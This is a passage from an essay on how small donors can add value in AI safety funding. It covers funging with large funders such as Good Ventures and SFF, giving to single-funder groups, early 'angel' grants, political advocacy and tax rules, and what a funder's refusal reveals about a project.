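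Some readers used the reviews to decide where to give. One said that the 2020 review had moved them further towards the LTFF, and another used it to assess organisations quickly when a donation match began. A reader of the 2021 review wanted Larks to name a favourite among the organisations doing their own research, as well as the LTFF and BERI, and thought this would be more informative to larger funders and to the LTFF. If those funders had acted on Larks' judgement, it could have influenced far more money than Larks gave.

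In the 2021 review, the last in the series, Larks wrote that the field had grown and there was less time to cover it, so more of the work went into collecting scattered information and less into analysis. Larks asked for a research assistant to help with the next review.

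## What can a small donor add now that the funders have changed?

In 2022, the year after Larks' last review, AI safety briefly had a second very rich funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave heavily to effective altruist causes until FTX went bankrupt that November. Dustin Moskovitz later wrote that FTX's arrival "felt like plurality was happening", and that he became fixated on finding other donors after it collapsed.

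In June 2024 Good Ventures, his foundation with Cari Tuna, announced that it was leaving some areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, because its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many. Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, a small donor asked for a list of the areas to see which groups might now be short of money. Moskovitz preferred not to give details because he expected critics to use them against him.

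Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had helped SFF choose its grants that year and published a list of his own. Todd (2024), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, posted on 21 December, named many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might be sentient, outreach to high-school students, and the "rationality community", which includes MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization that runs the discussion site LessWrong. Open Philanthropy had agreed seven years earlier to pay half of MIRI's budget, but Open Philanthropy's main funder would no longer support MIRI.

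Good Ventures has since reversed part of this. In October 2025 it became open again to funding work on the moral status of AI systems, and agreed to consider more right-of-centre AI policy groups case by case. The next month Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, and said it wanted to serve more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors other than Good Ventures had by then given more than $300 million on its advice, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of this went to global health.

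The amount of money in the field has also grown. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated in March that 30 to 60 people direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year in AI safety grants, and expected the total to pass $1 billion soon. Coefficient, still the largest funder, gave nearly $40 million in 2025 to MATS, a research fellowship, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. Other funders give less. SFF gave just over $19 million in the 2024 round that Todd advised on, and Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for work on countries other than the United States and China.

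Much larger sums may come from AI companies and their staff. Berger expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Anthropic did so in autumn 2026. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. In *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, Pillai put the company's pledge at $48 billion. These figures cover all charitable causes, and AI safety may receive only a small part.

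### Groups that Good Ventures will not fund

If Good Ventures would give MIRI nothing regardless of what other donors did, it would have no grant to cut in response to a $1,000 gift, so the funging rate with Good Ventures would be zero. The formula from the first section then reduces to *m*, the good that another dollar does at the charity.

The funging rate is slightly above zero if Good Ventures might resume funding, because larger reserves can still shrink a later grant. Suppose someone gave to a group studying AI sentience in the summer of 2025 and saw a 10% chance that Good Ventures would fund the subject again. If they expected it, in that case, to give 50 cents less for each dollar the group already had, the expected funging rate would have been 0.05.

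Other funders can respond too, and SFF matters most for these groups. Todd guessed that groups in the categories Good Ventures had dropped, or did not fully fund, could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in the field. He estimated that the minimum good per dollar they had to promise to get a grant was 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round. On his estimate, SFF was turning down projects in these categories that would have easily qualified elsewhere.

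A high bar also reduces the loss from funging with SFF. Suppose the bar is 1 unit of good per dollar for groups that Good Ventures supports and 2 for the others. A donor gives to an excluded group where a dollar does 2.5 units of good, and for each dollar given, SFF moves 50 cents to another excluded group at the bar. The gift then does 2.25 units of good per dollar, a tenth less than if SFF had not responded. If SFF instead moves the 50 cents to a group at the bar that Good Ventures also supports, the gift does 1.75 units per dollar.

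Todd did not publish a calculation behind the 1.5 to 3 figure, which describes one round two years ago. He expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, which was one of his reasons for giving at once. At least one reader took the advice and sold $200,000 more in OpenAI shares than planned, to have money ready to donate.

A low funging rate also doesn't show that a charity needs the money. Todd thought the Center for AI Safety and its political arm could use more than the $2.7 million SFF had given them, and noted that Open Philanthropy did not fund them. Another donor, who reviewed 28 AI safety groups on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the Center was good but not short of funds.

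Funders who like the same group face the giver's dilemma. In 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure built Lightcone Commons, a platform to ease it. When two funders on the platform want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If a small donor brings $10,000, a large one brings $10 million, and both want to fund a $100,000 project, the small donor pays about $100. That $100 only replaces money the large donor would have given, but the small donor has $9,900 left, minus a 5% fee on grants, for projects the large donor doesn't want to fund. Neither gains much by waiting for the other, as long as both are honest about what they want to fund.

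### Giving to a group with one main donor

Todd also saw a case for giving to groups that Good Ventures does support. Such groups often get 80% of their money from it, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation". He thought a donor who helped diversify their funding could probably do somewhat more good per dollar than Good Ventures.

Funging doesn't remove this benefit. Suppose a charity has a budget of $1 million, including $800,000 from Good Ventures. If a new donor gives $10,000 and Good Ventures keeps its grant the same, Good Ventures' share falls to 79.2%. If Good Ventures gives $10,000 less, its share falls to 79%. Either way the charity depends a little less on Good Ventures, though one such gift would hardly help if Good Ventures left. Small donors provide substantial protection only in large numbers, as MIRI's did in 2017.

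The 2024 withdrawal showed that the danger was real. According to a reply to the forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the research group Rethink Priorities lost support for its work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates. The Navigation Fund, a newer grantmaker, agreed to fund the insect research through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding.

Moskovitz wanted more donors too. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, told him that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged Lightcone from building tools to attract new donors and had declined to pay for one. Moskovitz accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost.

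New donors may spread the risk less than their number suggests, because many of them hold the same kind of asset. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main funder, were also heavily invested in AI. One person Chen consulted relayed an estimate from the AI model Claude of a 10% chance that the leading AI companies would fall drastically in value or revenue within two years, but would personally have guessed higher. If that happened, a donor with a salary from another industry could keep giving when the large funders cut back. Others Chen consulted cautioned that the rest of the economy might fall too, and that AI safety funding might matter much less if AI had stalled.

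### Finding projects early

A small donor can also try to reach a project before the large funders do. Todd advised small donors to act as "angel donors", like the angel investors who back start-ups first. He thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss new groups that needed less than $250,000, grants to individuals, and anything urgent. The donor would pay for the first months and then point Open Philanthropy to whatever worked.

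The funging rate is close to zero at the start, because the large funder doesn't know about the project. It becomes negative if the early money leads to a large grant that would not otherwise have happened. Timaeus, a small research group, got a start-up grant through the crowdfunding site Manifund and money from Open Philanthropy several months later. This is the pattern Todd had in mind, but the order of events doesn't show that the first grant caused the second.

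In another case, the research group Arb had raised about $10,000 for an overview of AI safety when an Open Philanthropy employee learned of the project from a forum post and planned to recommend a further $5,000. The employee said the project would have been eligible for one of Open Philanthropy's open calls. If Arb had known about the call and applied, Open Philanthropy might have paid for the whole project. If so, the early donors saved Open Philanthropy some money and the project some time. The person who wrote the post may have added more than any of the donors, by telling a funder about work it had overlooked.

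Large funders have begun to look harder for new work. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders to start ambitious AI safety projects, and Hazell describes grantmakers who recruit founders instead of waiting for applications. AI companies have also begun to support outside researchers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers them up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service. An unknown researcher therefore has more places to apply than in 2021, when Larks valued the LTFF for reaching such people.

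The shortage of people to judge these projects is still a reason to follow Todd's advice. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to reach anyone because there are so few grantmakers. 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient, and the warning appears in a guide meant to recruit grantmakers, but Hazell's count of 30 to 60 people supports it. A donor who knows a capable researcher can decide in a week. Donors who don't can give through Manifund's regranting programme, which lets chosen individuals make small, early grants with other people's money.

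### Distrust of Open Philanthropy's judgement

As a rule of thumb, the donor who reviewed 28 groups did not want to fund anything that Open Philanthropy had funded. The donor thought there was an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy had bad judgement about AI policy. Open Philanthropy seemed unwilling to support policy groups that prioritized extinction risk or worked against AI companies, and the donor wanted to fund groups that did both.

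One reader called the position bizarre, arguing that Open Philanthropy might be wrong about policy but would have to be wrong in a very particular way for its approval to count against a group. The reader would have been more sympathetic to the argument that other kinds of policy work were neglected.

The donor then softened the rule, treating Open Philanthropy's support as only weak to moderate evidence that a group followed the wrong strategy. The donor disregarded that evidence after looking at what the group did. For example, Palisade Research was one of the donor's five favourites even though Open Philanthropy had recently recommended a grant to it.

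The formula suggests a better reason for caution than the donor's. If the donor thinks Open Philanthropy's next policy grant would do harm, *a* is negative, and freeing its money is bad even when the charity is excellent. With *m* = 3, *a* = −1 and a funging rate of one half, the gift is worth 1 per dollar instead of 3. Habryka, who told Moskovitz that the combined grants of Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy were "quite bad for the world", would have this reason for caution. He expected most readers to disagree, and for those who do, *a* is positive.

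Moskovitz wrote that he did not "sufficiently trust" Open Philanthropy's judgement either, because he had disliked too many outcomes of its grants. But he mostly objected to its support for people on the fringe, while the donor wanted it to oppose AI companies more openly, so a group that satisfied one of them might well put off the other.

### Political advocacy

In 2026 another forum writer advised donors to move money from research to lobbying. Donors can deduct gifts to American charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, but the law limits how much these may lobby and bars them from supporting candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit as long as its main purpose is social welfare, but donors cannot deduct gifts to it. Many foundations and employers' matching schemes cannot give much to 501(c)(4)s, and Coefficient has been cautious about them, so the writer concluded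 that individuals were best placed to fund them.

By the writer's figures, federal lobbying by the AI industry cost more than $100 million in 2025, compared with $310,000 for the biggest 501(c)(4) that works on AI safety. It is hard to say what another $1,000 would change, because the industry can respond by spending more.

The writer also found only three policy grants among the 158 grants Coefficient's AI fund made in 2025. A reader then listed several that a search for the word "policy" had missed, including grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security. The writer accepted the correction but said these recipients all seemed to be ordinary charities, so the point about lobbying groups still held.

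The lost deduction matters less to small donors than to rich ones. Since 2026, Americans who itemise their deductions can't deduct the first 0.5% of their income that they give away. A $1,000 gift from someone who earns $200,000 therefore costs the same whether it goes to a charity or a lobbying group. By the writer's figures, someone who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a charity pays only $658,750 after the tax saving, which they would lose by giving to a lobbying group instead.

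One commenter questioned whether the legal category was the right guide. Several charities, including Palisade and PauseAI, also campaign publicly, and the commenter thought nearly all of them were short of money because most large funders disliked advocacy. The commenter's favourite lobbying group, ControlAI, only accepted gifts of $100,000 or more, so a small donor could not support it. One group on the writer's list does have a rich backer, since it started with $20 million from Anthropic.

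Advocacy is also hard for an outsider to judge. Lobbyists often work in private, and a clumsy campaign can do damage. One critic thought PauseAI US was likely to do more harm than good, partly because of a protest whose stated target the critic found misleading. The donor who reviewed 28 groups had read this criticism, but thought the mistake less serious and still ranked PauseAI US among the top five. Donations here displace little money from other funders, partly because cautious funders stay away, so a small donor has to judge such disputes without their help.

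Gifts to candidates suit small donors because American law caps what each person may give directly to a campaign. A billionaire therefore cannot fund a whole campaign through direct gifts, and a small gift displaces little other money. Rich donors can still spend as much as they like through independent political committees.

### What does a refusal show?

All this advice sends small donors towards projects that large funders have not supported, and some of those projects lack support because they are bad. Forum users call this problem adverse selection. If skilled funders have already supported the best projects, the rest are worse than average.

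To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose 30% of projects are good, and a funder accepts 80% of the good ones it examines and 20% of the bad ones. Only about 10% of the projects it rejects are good, while the share among projects it never examined is still 30%. A donor who thinks an unfunded project is equally likely to have been rejected or never examined should put the chance that it is good at about 20%.

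The 2024 withdrawal is close to the second case. Good Ventures told the groups it dropped that its decision was "not reflective of the value of their work", and Berger confirmed that Good Ventures had made the decision itself rather than leaving Open Philanthropy to weigh the costs and benefits. Moskovitz said he would rather "leave potential value on the table" than stay responsible for people he could not vet. A group that lost its grant this way had often passed Open Philanthropy's review before, which counts in its favour.

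A shortage of staff has also kept money from good projects. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that it had made too few such grants over a year or two because it lacked people to assess them. But he said that when his team looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start. A technical group that applied and waited without getting a grant might therefore have been unlucky, but a claim that it was one of dozens of excellent neglected projects would be harder to believe.

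Refusals to fund work for reputational reasons are the hardest to interpret. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (Telleen-Lawton, 2025) summarises Habryka's view that Moskovitz's growing concern for his reputation had put Open Philanthropy in a "straight jacket". Moskovitz objected that people reduced everything he said to public relations, when he also meant stress, attention and political influence. But he did think research on AI sentience could lead the public to mistake worries about AI for a film plot about machines waking up.

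If Moskovitz was right, the harm falls on the whole field, whoever pays for the research. He hoped another funder would reduce it by explaining the research as well as paying for it. A commenter doubted this, because other funders might care less about the public's reaction, and recalled how quickly FTX's money had reached projects that later embarrassed everyone. A small donor need not treat the refusal as evidence about the quality of the research, but should still lower their estimate of its value to account for the harm Moskovitz feared.

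Todd noted that many think tanks outside the United States avoid American money so as not to seem under foreign influence. A local donor can give to them with little risk of replacing money that Good Ventures would have given. Since these groups never asked Good Ventures for a grant, the lack of one isn't evidence about the quality of their work.

Outsiders often cannot tell these cases apart. The director of the Center for AI Policy, which Open Philanthropy turned down, said he did not know what criteria it had used. SFF was more open after its 2024 round and listed the groups that would have received more if it had given out another $5 million or $10 million. SFF had examined the groups on that list and would have funded more of their work, though Todd warned that the recommenders had put less thought into this part.

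Charities can also publish what funders said about them. The AI Safety and Governance Fund told forum readers that two SFF recommenders had rated it well, while a third feared it would flood effective altruism with newcomers who lacked the background to follow its arguments. The third still thought it might deserve some support, but ranked others higher. A reader replied that AI safety needed large numbers of ordinary people to create political pressure. A donor who agreed with that reply would have little reason to withhold money because of the refusal, since it rested on a disagreement about strategy.
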